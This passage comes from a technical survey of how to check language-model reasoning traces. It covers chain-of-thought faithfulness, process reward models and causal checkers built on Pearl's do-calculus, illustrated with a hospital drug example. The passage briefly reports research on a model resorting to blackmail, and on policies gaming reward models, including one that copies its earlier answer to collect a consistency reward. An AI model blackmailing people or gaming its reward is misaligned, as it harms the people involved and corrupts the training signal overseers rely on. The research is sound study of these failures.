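The model seems to rely on this step in normal use and to stop relying on it when the step looks wrong. So when an edit leaves the answer unchanged, the original step may have mattered more than the result suggests. The attention experiment covers one model and very easy arithmetic, and forcing an attention pattern is an unnatural intervention. But Macar and colleagues found a similar problem in a very different setting. When they inserted handwritten sentences, or sentences from other traces, to discourage blackmail, the effect was close to zero. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail.

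Resampling of this kind is probably the best available compromise. Given the same preceding text, only chance determines which sentence the model writes next, so comparing the outcomes is much like a randomised trial. Resampling cannot show what the model would do with a sentence it would never write. The comparison with a model trained to answer directly requires no edits, but it shows only whether a model needs to reason to learn a task, not whether a particular trace led to a particular answer.

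### What a step reward cannot measure

A process reward model (PRM) scores the text, regardless of which model wrote it. If two models write the same three lines for the baker's problem, but only one needs them to reach the answer, 3, the PRM gives both traces the same scores, however good its training labels are. To find out whether a model used a step, one has to change the text and run that model again.

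Training on step scores can improve the written reasoning without changing how the model chooses its answers. This may have happened in Kim and colleagues' chess experiment, where rewarding accurate claims greatly improved the reasoning traces but barely changed how often the model found the best move. They did not test this by editing the traces to see whether the model's moves changed.

Training could directly reward a model for relying on its written reasoning, as Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues did with CIR. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* proposes dropping a random step during training, then rewarding the model if its answer changes and penalising it if it doesn't. This would discourage padding, but it would also penalise a model for double-checking a calculation or recovering from a missing step, so a model could earn the reward by becoming less robust.

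A student who only needs valid steps can use a trace even if the model did not rely on it, but someone who reads an agent's trace to find out why it acted needs to know that the stated reasons influenced the action. Outsiders often cannot test this on closed models. Han and colleagues could not run their standard test, which puts flawed reasoning into the trace, because providers often block direct edits. When the researchers put the flawed reasoning into the conversation instead, the models often treated it as something the user had written.

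## Can these checks tell an interventional claim from an associational one?

A trace can contain only correct arithmetic, and the model can rely on every line of it, yet the conclusion may still mistake an association for the effect of an intervention. Suppose a model is asked whether the drug in the hospital example helps patients, and it writes:

1. With the drug, 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50% of patients recovered.
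2. Without it, 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 70% = 60% recovered.
3. The difference is 50 − 60 = −10 points.
4. So giving a patient the drug lowers the chance of recovery by 10 points.

Line 4 is wrong because the drug raises recovery by 20 points in both severe and mild cases. A majority vote returns this wrong conclusion whenever most traces make the same mistake. A program that checks arithmetic passes the first three lines but can't test the fourth, which contains no calculation. A causal check can reject line 4, but it also needs a causal graph, which here has three arrows: severity → drug, severity → recovery and drug → recovery.

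### How the graph exposes the mistake

Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, gives a test for whether adjusting for a set of variables Z removes confounding. Z satisfies this back-door criterion for the effect of X on Y if

- no variable in Z is a direct or indirect effect of X, and
- Z blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X.

A path is any chain of arrows, whichever way they point. Z usually blocks a path by containing a variable on it. The exception is a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path point to, as in A → C ← B. A collider blocks the path by itself, and adjusting for it opens the path. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, illustrates this with two coin tosses, which become dependent once we learn that at least one coin landed tails.

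The hospital graph has one back-door path, drug ← severity → recovery. Severity blocks it. Line 4 adjusts for nothing, which leaves the path open. If Z satisfies the criterion, the effect of the intervention follows from observed rates:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

With severity as Z, this gives the 65% and 45% calculated at the start.

Do-calculus, from the same 1995 paper, covers more cases. It consists of three rules for rewriting a probability. Rule 1 adds or drops an observation, rule 2 exchanges an intervention for an observation, and rule 3 adds or drops an intervention. Each rule applies only if certain variables are independent in a version of the graph with some arrows removed. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) describes the procedure as applying the rules until no "do" remains. For the drug, one first splits the patients by severity:

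P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ P(recovery | do(drug), severity) × P(severity | do(drug))

Rule 3 turns the last term into P(severity), because the drug does not affect severity. Rule 2 turns the other term into P(recovery | drug, severity), because conditioning on severity blocks the back-door path. The result is the adjustment formula. Line 4 of the trace replaces P(recovery | do(drug)) with P(recovery | drug), which rule 2 does not allow while the back-door path is open.

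Pearl did not know in 1995 whether the three rules were enough to derive every effect that observational data can determine. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012) proves that they are, so if no sequence of rules removes the "do", observational data cannot determine the effect. This would happen if severity affected both treatment and recovery but the hospital had not recorded it. A checker should then reject any trace that derives a definite effect from the data.

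### What a PRM's score measures

Rollout labels come from an intervention on the trace, not on the patients. They estimate P(correct answer | do(opening lines)). But a PRM learns to predict these labels from text that a policy wrote. If the policy writes tidily on easy problems, tidy text will correlate with success, and the PRM can predict the labels well by rewarding tidiness. Tidying a bad trace would then raise its score without making it more likely to reach the correct answer.

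With unlimited data, a PRM could learn from the full text which lines lead to success. In practice it relies on whatever features predicted success in training, and those associations can stop holding when a policy changes its writing to gain reward. This may partly explain why PRMs with good benchmark results fail when a policy is optimized against them.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of the input a reward model's scores depend on. They removed the question, swapped it for another problem's question, or cut half of the solution's steps, then let the reward model choose among the solutions. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems. The first column uses 16 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the others use eight by a much weaker one-billion-parameter Llama model.

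| What the reward model reads | Skywork PRM, 1.5B | Llama ORM, 8B | Llama PRM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No selection) | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Solution without the question | 66.1% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| First half of the steps missing | 65.5% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Last half of the steps missing | 64.6% | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Another problem's question | 65.4% | 24.0% | 23.2% |

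Xu and colleagues conclude that the question matters little and that reward models judge coherence, but the Llama models evidently do compare the solution with the question when they have one. When they were given the wrong question, selecting with them did slightly worse than not selecting at all. For the Llama ORM, leaving out the question removes 3 of the 10.4 points that selection adds, as much as leaving out the first half of the solution. A reward model can also often infer a missing question, because solutions tend to repeat its numbers. The first column seems to support Xu and colleagues' conclusion, but selection adds only 2.1 points there even with the question.

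"Causality" in the paper's title refers to whether a solution follows from its question, and none of the problems is about cause and effect. Still, if reward models mainly detect consistency, they would probably wrongly give high scores to cases like the drug trace, which uses the numbers in the question, skips no calculation and ends with a conclusion that sounds as if it follows.

### Adjusting the score for style

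Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, apply the back-door formula to the PRM itself. They argue that stylistic features, like stock phrases or step length, influence how a trace reads and how annotators label it. Style would then be a confounder, like severity in the hospital example. A PRM trained on such labels learns E[label | trace] rather than the desired E[label | do(trace)]. In one of their examples, a PRM gave a score of 0.973 to a step containing the inequality 5 ≤ x ≤ −5, which no number can satisfy.

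Their method has three stages:

1. Extract features from the PRM's internal activity with sparse autoencoders.
2. Compare wrong steps that got high scores with all other steps, and pick the features whose activity differs most.
3. When scoring a step, set those features to a range of values in turn, and average the resulting scores according to how common each value is.

In beam search with three policies and two PRMs, the adjustment raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K, with improvement in all twelve comparisons. It lowered the scores of overrated wrong steps by about 0.04 on average and hardly changed the scores of other steps. Adjusting randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so the choice of features seems to matter.

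The causal interpretation is less convincing. Some severe patients took the drug and others did not, so a hospital can compare them. But a trace's style is part of its text, and nobody can observe the same text in a different style. Song and colleagues instead edit the PRM's internal activity and treat the result as that missing observation. They also chose the features because these accompany the PRM's mistakes, which does not establish that the features influenced the annotators. Even a perfect correction for style would not change the drug trace's score if its style is not suspicious.

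### Voting and search at each causal level

Sampling and search might still help if some of the traces reason correctly about interventions. Shrestha, Malberg and Groh (2025), in *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?*, tested this on CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions about associations, interventions and counterfactuals. Most of the questions supply probabilities, and a causal inference program determined the correct answers. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on 1,000 questions with realistic causal relationships:

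| Method | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 95.1% | 90.9% | 70.1% |
| One causal chain of thought | 93.1% | 88.3% | 65.3% |
| Vote among 10 such chains | 93.8% | 90.4% | 69.6% |
| Causal tree of thoughts | 96.3% | 91.9% | 76.4% |
| Causal program of thoughts | 91.6% | 94.4% | 92.5% |

The causal chain of thought is a prompt with six steps, which include extracting a causal graph and identifying the type of question. Voting among ten of these chains recovered some of what the prompt had lost, but did no better than simply asking the question. The tree version generates three candidates for each of the four hardest steps, rates them from 1 to 10 and continues from the best. It helped most with counterfactuals. (The paper's text describes it as losing accuracy on interventions and counterfactuals, but in its results the tree beats the plain question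 at both levels.)

The largest gain, shown in the last row, came from having GPT-4o write code for DoWhy, a causal inference library, and answer after seeing the output. This raised counterfactual accuracy by 22 points, while accuracy on associations fell slightly.

Shrestha and colleagues also classified 100 of GPT-4o's wrong answers to the plain questions. The model misread the question or its causal relationships in 42, applied the wrong formula in 27, relied on intuition instead of calculating in 23, and extracted the wrong numbers in 8. An arithmetic check would miss most of these errors.

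The sample left out CLadder's questions about which variables to adjust for because they need no calculation. It therefore does not directly test the decision that the drug trace gets wrong. GPT-4o is also an old model. DeepSeek-R1 already reached 81.9% on the counterfactual questions without a special prompt, and some newer models score nearly perfectly on CLadder.

### When correct answers split the vote

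A vote can fail on causal questions even if most of the traces are right, because the right traces may be split among several valid answers. Suppose that age also affects recovery but not treatment, and that the drug works partly by lowering fever. If the question asks for a set of variables to adjust for, "severity" and "severity and age" are both correct. "Fever" is wrong because fever is an effect of the drug, and adjusting for it alone leaves the back-door path open. Now suppose three of eight traces answer "fever", two "severity", two "severity and age", and one "nothing". The vote returns "fever" even though half of the traces are right.

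This example is adapted from Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, who prove a general result. If one wrong answer is more probable than each valid answer by at least δ, the probability that a vote among K traces returns a valid answer is at most

V × e^(−Kδ²/2)

where V is the number of valid answers that the policy can produce. Suppose valid answers have a total probability of 0.6, spread evenly over four answers, and a single wrong answer has the other 0.4. Each valid answer then has a probability of only 0.15, so δ is 0.25. The bound is 18% for 100 traces and below 1% for 200, although a single trace is right 60% of the time. (For eight traces the bound is above 1 and tells us nothing.) A perfect check of validity would need only one valid trace, and eight traces include at least one with probability 1 − 0.4^8, or 99.9%.

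### CALVER's six checks

Vaidya and colleagues' alternative to voting, CALVER, has the policy write each trace in six labelled parts. A program checks each part against a causal graph and gives it 0 or 1. In the fever example, two of the traces would score as follows:

| Part of the trace | What the program checks | "Severity and age" | "Fever" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | It is readable and matches the problem | 1 | 1 |
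| Query | It names the right treatment and outcome | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy | The proposed set satisfies the graphical test | 1 | 0 |
| Derivation record | It has the right format and names the right operation | 1 | 1 |
| Computed result | An independent calculation agrees | 1 | 0 |
| Answer | It follows from the result | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 6 | 3 |

CALVER returns the answer from the trace with the highest total, or from the earliest of the tied traces if there is a tie. It needs no training or answer key and takes a few milliseconds per trace. The drug trace would fail the strategy check because it adjusts for nothing.

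The main test used 126 problems with several valid answers from CLEAR, a benchmark about causal graphs. For each problem, versions of Qwen2.5-7B wrote sets of eight traces, and all the methods chose from the same 1,111 sets:

| Method of selection | Valid answers |
|---|---|
| First trace | 24.8% |
| Language model as judge | 27.4% |
| The policy's own confidence | 30.1% |
| Reward model (Skywork Reward V2 8B) | 30.5% |
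| Majority vote | 30.9% |
| CALVER | 42.1% |
| At least one valid answer among the eight | 51.8% |

CALVER's accuracy fell to 23.5% when the validity checks were removed and only the format checks remained, so the causal test accounts for the gain. The split votes that the theorem describes were also common. An invalid answer was the clear winner of the vote in 226 of the 576 sets with at least one valid answer, and CALVER chose a valid answer in 68.6% of those 226 sets.

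The reward model in the table read only the trace. In a separate run with the full problem statement, it improved by 5.5 points to 25.7%, which was about the same as the vote (25.8%) and below CALVER (38.7%). A larger judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was tested on a harder set of problems. It wrote sensible critiques that named missed back-door paths, but its choices were no better than a vote. That model dates from 2024, and current ones might judge better.

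CALVER had an advantage on these problems because its validity checker uses the same graph and test as the grader. Applying this test directly to each final answer would, by definition, reach 51.8%. CALVER falls short of that because it adds up all six checks, so a badly formatted trace with a valid answer can lose to a well-formatted one with an invalid answer. Given a correct graph, an ordinary solver could find a valid set without a language model.

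The experiments with causal graphs described in prose are therefore more informative. In each trace, the model had to build its own graph from the description. CALVER checked the trace against that graph, and the answer was graded against the hidden original. Accuracy rose from 50.8% with voting to 75.0% when the text named every arrow, and from 33.3% to 50.9% when it was an ordinary narrative with distracting details. Only 34% of the graphs built from narratives were exactly right, but errors in a graph don't always affect the answer.

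Extracting one graph and solving the problem exactly often works even better. In another set of tests, this approach scored 92.8% against CALVER's 83.7% when the text stated the arrows, and 96.7% against 82.4% when it described mechanisms. On narratives the two were about equal (83.7% and 85.6%). Checking each trace separately seems most useful when different readings of a text produce different graphs.

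### Can a PRM learn the causal check?

Vaidya and colleagues also trained a PRM to predict CALVER's total score. They tested it on 4,500 sets of eight traces about whether a treatment's average effect exceeds a given threshold. A calculation from the full model determined the right answers, so here the checker and the grader were different. The vote got 77.0% right, the PRM 77.1% and CALVER 79.9%. At least one trace was right in 84.3% of the sets.

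The PRM's typical error was 0.83 points on a scale from 0 to 6, which is enough to rank a trace that scores 5 above one that scores 6. Such errors matter because choosing the best trace depends on ranking the top traces correctly. But the PRM had only half a billion parameters, and the possible gain was small. A larger PRM might do better, so the result is weak evidence that PRMs cannot learn causal checks.

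A trace can also get a perfect score from CALVER and still have the wrong answer. This happened in 51 of the 585 traces about treatment effects that scored 6. In 45 of the 51, the effect was so close to the threshold that the permitted rounding error could change the verdict. The other six included the treatment itself among the variables to adjust for. Vaidya and colleagues prove that, if the graph and the probabilities are correct, a trace with a perfect score that avoids both problems must be right. None of the traces that met these stricter conditions was wrong.

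### Checking a derivation with do-calculus

Two causal expressions can look different and mean the same thing. In the hospital graph, P(recovery | do(drug), severity) equals P(recovery | drug, severity), but a program that compares text would mark them as different. He, Huang and colleagues (2026) present DoVerifier in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*. The program starts from one expression and applies the rules of do-calculus and probability in every permitted way until it reaches the other expression or its step limit. It would accept this pair but reject the drug trace's replacement of P(recovery | do(drug)) with P(recovery | drug).

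He and colleagues had four small models translate CLadder questions into formal expressions, and compared three ways of deciding whether an expression matched the correct one:

| Model | Identical text | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 60% | 73% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 80% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemma-7B | 80% | 58% | 84% |

For the last two models, GPT-4o accepted fewer expressions than the text comparison did. It must therefore have rejected many expressions that were identical to the correct one, which makes it a poor judge here. DoVerifier accepts only expressions it can derive, so in principle all the additional ones it accepts are sound. However, the expressions, as He and colleagues define them, contain no sums, so the program can check the two substitutions in the drug calculation but not the full adjustment formula.

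This test requires a correct expression for comparison. Vaidya and colleagues used DoVerifier without one, selecting the first trace whose own expression DoVerifier could prove. On 240 problems, this raised accuracy to 80.0%, from 49.6% when simply taking the first trace.

He and colleagues also gave the models feedback about possible violations of the causal rules, such as conditioning on a variable that the treatment affects, and let them try again. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 73% to 93%, and the other three models by 3 to 8 points. The researchers did not compare this with a second attempt without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from trying again. The feedback helped less when the model had drawn the wrong graph.

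### The same table with a different graph

A wrong graph can let a wrong conclusion pass. If the drug trace came with a graph that omitted the arrow from severity to drug, there would be no back-door path, so no adjustment would be needed and the recalculated effect would be −10 points. Vaidya and colleagues prove that a graph can be right about nearly every arrow and still lead to the wrong verdict, because a single missing arrow can hide a confounder. Better accuracy also doesn't show that a graph is right. In one of their tests, CALVER beat the vote by 14.7 points with the correct graph and by 6.6 points with a fully corrupted one.

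The data can expose some mistakes in a graph. Without an arrow between severity and drug, the two should be independent in this example, but 80% of severe cases got the drug and only 20% of mild ones did. A reversed arrow is harder to detect. If doctors recorded severity a week after treatment, and the drug often made the illness severe, the table could be identical. But severity would then be one of the ways the drug affects recovery, and adjusting for it would hide part of the harm. The drug would in fact lower recovery by 10 points, and line 4 would be correct.

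In Simpson's paradox, a relationship holds within every group but reverses in the total. Pearl explains that the two graphs can produce exactly the same data, so the data alone cannot show whether to trust the group results or the total. He contrasts gender, which a drug cannot change, with blood pressure, which it can. CALVER and DoVerifier would reject line 4 with the first graph and accept it with the second, and each verdict would be correct for the graph used.

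Observational studies usually cannot test the assumptions in a causal graph, as Pearl acknowledged in 1995. A randomised trial could measure the drug's effect directly. The table does not show when the doctors recorded severity, and asking them might be enough to choose between these two graphs.

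## Can rewards teach a model to reason about interventions?

The causal checks in the last section evaluate a trace against a causal graph that somebody has to supply. Reasoning about interventions therefore requires both deriving an intervention's effect from a given causal model and finding out which model is true. Rewards are much better suited to teaching the first. A program that has the hospital's graph can grade any number of answers about the drug, but the table alone is not enough to determine whether that graph is right.

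### Rewarding answers about a known model

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on a dataset called RLCausal. Each problem describes ten yes-or-no variables, the arrows between them, and how likely each value is given the variable's direct causes. It then asks one question about an association, an intervention or a counterfactual. The policy writes a trace and a probability distribution, and its reward is

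r = 0.8 × (answer correct) + 0.2 × (answer readable)

where each bracket is 1 or 0. The answer has to match the exact solution to two decimal places, and nothing in the reward depends on the steps.

Questions about interventions are usually easier than questions about associations when the problem supplies the full causal model. In the hospital example, calculating the recovery rate if everyone took the drug requires only the severity shares given in the table. To calculate the rate among patients who did take it, one first has to work out how many of them were severe cases. Outside such problems, questions about interventions are usually harder because the causal model is not given.

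RLVR beat supervised fine-tuning on association and intervention questions in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Its advantage also held when Lu and colleagues trained on one type of question and tested on another. When they trained and tested on the same type, RLVR did worse than fine-tuning on counterfactuals at every model size, and on all three types with the 3-billion-parameter model.

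The fine-tuned models answered directly, without writing out their reasoning, so the comparison mixes the effect of the reward with the effect of written reasoning. On association and intervention questions, the 32-billion-parameter model did better when it reasoned with no additional training than when it answered directly after fine-tuning.

The traces give better evidence that the reward itself helped. Lu and colleagues used o4-mini to check 80 traces per question type for derivation errors, such as assuming a false independence or treating an intervention as an observation. The two larger models made fewer of these errors after training. They also learned to sum over one or two variables at a time instead of writing one huge sum. The smallest model, whose calculations had rarely succeeded, mostly stopped calculating and guessed. So rewarding answers can reduce the kind of confusion that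 led to the false conclusion in the drug trace, at least when the question is explicitly about an intervention and the model can already do some of the calculation.

Counterfactuals require an additional assumption. The hospital's recovery rates don't determine whether half or all of the severe patients who recovered with the drug did so because of it. RLCausal resolves this by treating a variable's outcomes under different conditions as independent draws. On that assumption, 20% of these patients would have recovered anyway, and the other 80% recovered because of the drug. A standard way to calculate this in a larger graph is to build a twin network, which contains real and hypothetical copies of the variables that share the same hidden factors. Lu and colleagues never saw a language model attempt this in the traces they read, before or after training, and explaining the method in the prompt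 made little difference to accuracy.

### Counterfactuals in code

Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, had more success with short programs that contain a hidden number. In one of their programs, r is a whole number from 2 to 8. If x is above 15, the program returns x + r when r is below 5 and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. Suppose it returned 23 for x = 20. What would it have returned for x = 10? The answer takes three steps:

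1. Abduction: infer the hidden number from what happened. Only r = 3 gives 23.
2. Intervention: change x to 10 and keep r at 3.
3. Prediction: run the program again, which gives 3 − 10 = −7.

If the question states that r is 3, it becomes a question about an intervention, and the model can skip the first step, inferring r. Accuracy was 25–40% lower on the counterfactual versions than on the interventional ones, even for strong 2025 models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that many earlier tests of counterfactual reasoning were too easy because they left nothing to infer.

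They then trained small Qwen2.5 models on programs with simple if-else conditions. One version learned to imitate traces by a stronger reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The other learned by RLVR, with a reward only for the exact answer. When several hidden numbers fitted the observation, the policy had to give every possible result. The table shows the share of exact answers for the 7-billion-parameter model:

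| Test programs | Untrained | Imitation | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple if-else, as in training | 13.9% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
| Longer if-else | 28.2% | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Several hidden numbers | 17.9% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| While loops | 3.3% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

RLVR also improved accuracy on word problems with a hidden quantity, such as an undisclosed service fee, while imitation did not. But 8.1% on while loops is still far below the imitated model's 63.1%. At 1.5 billion parameters, imitation was also far better than RLVR on the type of program used in training (44.4% against 20.2%).

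To see what the models had learned, Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini rate each trace separately for its plan (whether it went through the three steps in order) and its calculations. The RLVR models had the best plans on every test, but their calculations got much worse on the unfamiliar programs. On these programs, the imitating models often abandoned abduction, typically trying every possible value or assuming one because the problem looked too complex.

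RLVR probably taught counterfactual reasoning here, but not in RLCausal, because the untrained policy sometimes succeeded on these problems. A program with one small hidden number leaves few possible values to consider, whereas RLCausal's counterfactuals involve many hidden factors and require an answer correct to two decimal places.

### Training on causal simulators

A model can produce successes to learn from by starting with very small systems. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write causal simulators as Python programs, adding one variable at a time up to ten. The variables had meaningless four-letter names, so the model being trained could not rely on memorised facts. This model, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, first answered questions about systems with two variables, and a program ran the simulator to check the answers. The model then trained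 on its own correct traces and moved on to systems with four, six and eight variables. For the same total number of questions, this worked better than training only on the smallest systems or only on the largest.

Training raised the model's accuracy on new simulators from 14.73% to 39.18%, compared with 44.73% for GPT-5.5. On simulators about medical concepts, which the model had not trained on, accuracy rose from 18.26% to 31.07%. That is well below GPT-5.5's 60.88% and also below the 39.59% scored by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without this training. The improvement therefore carries over to new subjects, but choosing a newer model of similar size helped more on the medical simulators.

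Astorga and colleagues grade counterfactuals more leniently than Vashishtha and colleagues. If several hidden states fit the observation, they accept the outcome under any of those states. If the question is whether a recovered patient would have recovered without the drug, and the observation fits either answer, both "yes" and "no" would pass. A policy can therefore earn the reward without inferring that the evidence leaves the question open.

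The simulators don't have to come from a stronger model, since a 7-billion-parameter model improved about as much from simulators it had written itself as from ones written by GPT-5. This is possible because running a program gives the right answer for that program, even if the program doesn't match reality. But if a simulator of the hospital left out the arrow from severity to the drug, training on it would reward the model for concluding that the drug does harm.

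### A reward for undoing a change

*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes double counterfactual consistency, a reward that needs neither a simulator nor known answers. The policy answers a question, changes something in it and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. The reward is 1 if the first and third answers match. For the baker, the policy might answer 3 bags for the original 4 trays, change the number of trays to 5 and answer 5 bags, then return to 4 trays and answer 3 bags again.

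The policy can see its first answer while it writes the third, so the easiest way to earn the reward is to copy the first answer. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this shortcut and show it in a trace from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that they deliberately trained for too long. In the problem, Randolph is 55 and reveals his age only if he is at least 63 years older than Sydney, who is 50; otherwise the answer is 0. The model wrote that 55 is at least 63 and answered 55. Its third question did not undo the change it had made. There it wrote that the rule called for a random number but answered 55 again, which matched its first answer, though both were wrong.

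Stopping training early limits the copying, and generating the three parts separately would prevent it. But if the policy undoes the change perfectly, the third question is the same as the first, so the reward mainly tests whether the policy gives the same answer twice. It never checks the middle answer, the only one about the changed situation. A policy that always confuses association with intervention would calculate an effect of −10 points for the hospital both times and receive the full reward.

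The method still helped on some tests. Lin and colleagues used it to select answers by resampling until the first and third answers matched, which took about four attempts on average. This improved most models' accuracy on school mathematics problems with an added condition or irrelevant information, and training on the reward gave slightly larger gains. On altered programming questions, the method helped the Llama models but hurt others. Its benefit seems to depend on whether the policy can already make and reverse a change correctly.

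### What a step reward could check in a known model

None of these four studies rewarded individual steps, although a program could check many such steps. For an intervention, it could check that the trace removes the arrows into the variable being set, keeps the other arrows and uses the right probabilities. The symbolic causal checkers already do part of this. For a counterfactual, a program could test whether the inferred hidden values reproduce the observation, whether the trace keeps those values afterwards, and whether it changes only what the question specifies. In the example program, r = 4 would fail the first test because it gives 24, not 23.

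Such checks would catch a trace that assumes a hidden value and gets the right answer by luck. They could also give partial credit when every final answer in a group is wrong. But a reward can only reinforce steps that the policy sometimes writes. Lu and colleagues' models never tried to build a twin network, so rewarding one would not have helped until they had seen examples.

### Why more observations do not settle the question

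Finding the true causal model is harder because different models can produce the same data. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost every causal model, there is another that matches it on all observations but differs on the effect of some intervention. Likewise, two models can match on the result of every possible experiment and differ on a counterfactual. There are exceptions, such as a model in which one variable always copies another, so that experiments settle every counterfactual about the two. But a model picked at random has essentially no chance of being an exception.

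If two causal models produce the same observations, a reward for predicting those observations gives both the same score, even if they disagree about the effect of an intervention. More data of the same kind or more computation does not help, because the observations don't distinguish the two models. Assumptions, such as those in a causal graph, can sometimes supply the missing information.

The theorem limits what observational data can establish, but it does not rule out a language model learning what causes what from text. Besides observations, text includes reports of randomised trials, descriptions of mechanisms and remarks about which event came first. For example, a sentence reporting that 65% of patients recovered in the treated group of a trial and 45% in the other contains information about an intervention, even though the model only reads it.

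### Learning how to experiment

A passive learner can also pick up a method for running experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to imitate an expert in simulated systems with five variables. In each new system, the expert first set each variable in turn to see what happened, then chose the best action for raising a given variable. The agent received no rewards and ran no experiments during training.

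Variable D never affected variable E in the training systems, even indirectly, but it was the strongest influence on E in the test systems. The agent ran its own experiments, discovered the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more often than they matched rules based on correlations. In another test, only five of ten variables mattered, and the agent learned to experiment on just those, even for combinations it had never seen. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text, could also experiment in new situations after a few examples with explanations.

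This does not contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because the agent collected interventional data during the test. Observation alone was not enough when Lampinen and colleagues tested it. The expert was also optimal and the systems were simple. Copying the routine of setting every variable once is much easier than designing a hospital trial.

### When experiments and observations conflict

Having experimental results does not guarantee that a model will use them. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small transformers from scratch on simulated worlds in which a hidden confounder makes X and Y negatively correlated, although raising X raises Y. The three models below trained with different kinds of evidence in their input. Xun then asked each what would happen to Y at various settings of X in 50 new worlds, and recorded the direction of the effect:

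| Evidence in the input | Right direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and experiments | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Experiments only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The first row is unsurprising, since observations cannot determine the direction when the confounder is hidden. The second row is more worrying because the input included experiments on X. Doubling the number of experiments did not help, but deleting the observations did. The same model was then right in seven of the nine worlds Xun could score after the deletion. It had learned to read experiments but mostly followed the correlation when the input also included observations. With four experiments in the input, adding one observation did little harm, adding two weakened the predicted effect, and adding four often reversed it.

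However, the effect of X on Y was positive in every training world, so a model could do well by always answering that Y rises. When Xun tested the models on graphs from CLadder, which include negative effects, the models predicted a positive effect in about 96% of cases where the true effect was negative. Xun then retrained them with effects in both directions. On worlds like those in training, the model given only experiments now inferred the direction from them, while the model given both kinds of evidence learned almost nothing from the experiments. So the conflict seems real, but the 41 correct answers overstate how well the original model used the evidence.

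These models had about 26 million parameters and took numbers as input, not language. A version with 0.93 billion parameters still got the direction wrong in 14 of 44 worlds with mixed evidence, compared with 3 of 50 with experiments only. These results don't show that a large language model would ignore a clinical trial, but the test is easy to repeat on one. Researchers could give the model the hospital's records together with trial results, then remove the records and see whether its conclusion changes. This resembles the edits researchers make to a model's own trace, except that it changes the evidence.

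### Moving the choice of graph outside the model

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that fine-tuning, preference training and examples in a prompt all fail for a mathematical reason. They treat the model as a scorer that gives each text a weighted sum of fixed features. If the features of two texts have a similarity of at least 1 − δ, where 1 means identical, the scores can differ by at most

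Bκ√(2δ)

where B limits the size of the weights and κ the size of the features. With Bκ = 10 and δ = 0.005, the largest possible difference is 1. Descriptions of two large graphs can differ in only a few words, so δ shrinks as the graphs grow, and the scorer can hardly tell them apart.

The bound is correct, but it applies only if training barely changes the model's internal features, and large language models need not train that way. It also isn't specific to causes, since the same argument would apply to any two long texts that differ in one crucial word. Roy and Parbhoo's main example, a chain A → B → C and a fork A ← B → C, illustrates a different problem. They write that the two are not Markov equivalent, which would mean that observations could distinguish them. But the two are equivalent, because both make A and C independent once B is known, so no method could tell them apart from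 observations alone.

The proposed alternative is a loop. A language model suggests several candidate graphs, and a program finds the question about an intervention that would best distinguish them, such as whether setting A would change C. The model answers, and the program updates the probability of each graph using Bayes' rule. If two graphs start at 50% and the answers are 90% reliable, one answer that fits only the first graph raises that graph's probability to 90%, and a second independent answer raises it to about 99%.

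The loop is a sensible way to learn from experiments, but its "interventions" are questions to the same language model, not actual experiments. The model has only the original description to work from. If that description fits both the chain and the fork, the model's answer about what setting A would do is a guess. Asking again adds little because the model is likely to repeat its errors.

On Corr2Cause, a benchmark about which causal conclusions follow from a list of correlations, the loop raised the F1 score of the model GLM-5.1 from 34.2 to 93.2. This large gain shows better reasoning from given information, not discovery, because the correct answers follow logically from the description. Roy and Parbhoo's new test, with up to 24 variables, is weaker evidence because the correct answer to all 18,000 questions is "no". A program that always answered "no" would score 100%, while GLM-5.1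 with the loop scored 83% to 86%.

### What a step reward could check when the model is unknown

With real experiments, the loop also suggests what to reward. The expected value of an experiment is the amount by which it should reduce uncertainty about the graph:

H(now) − average H(after the result)

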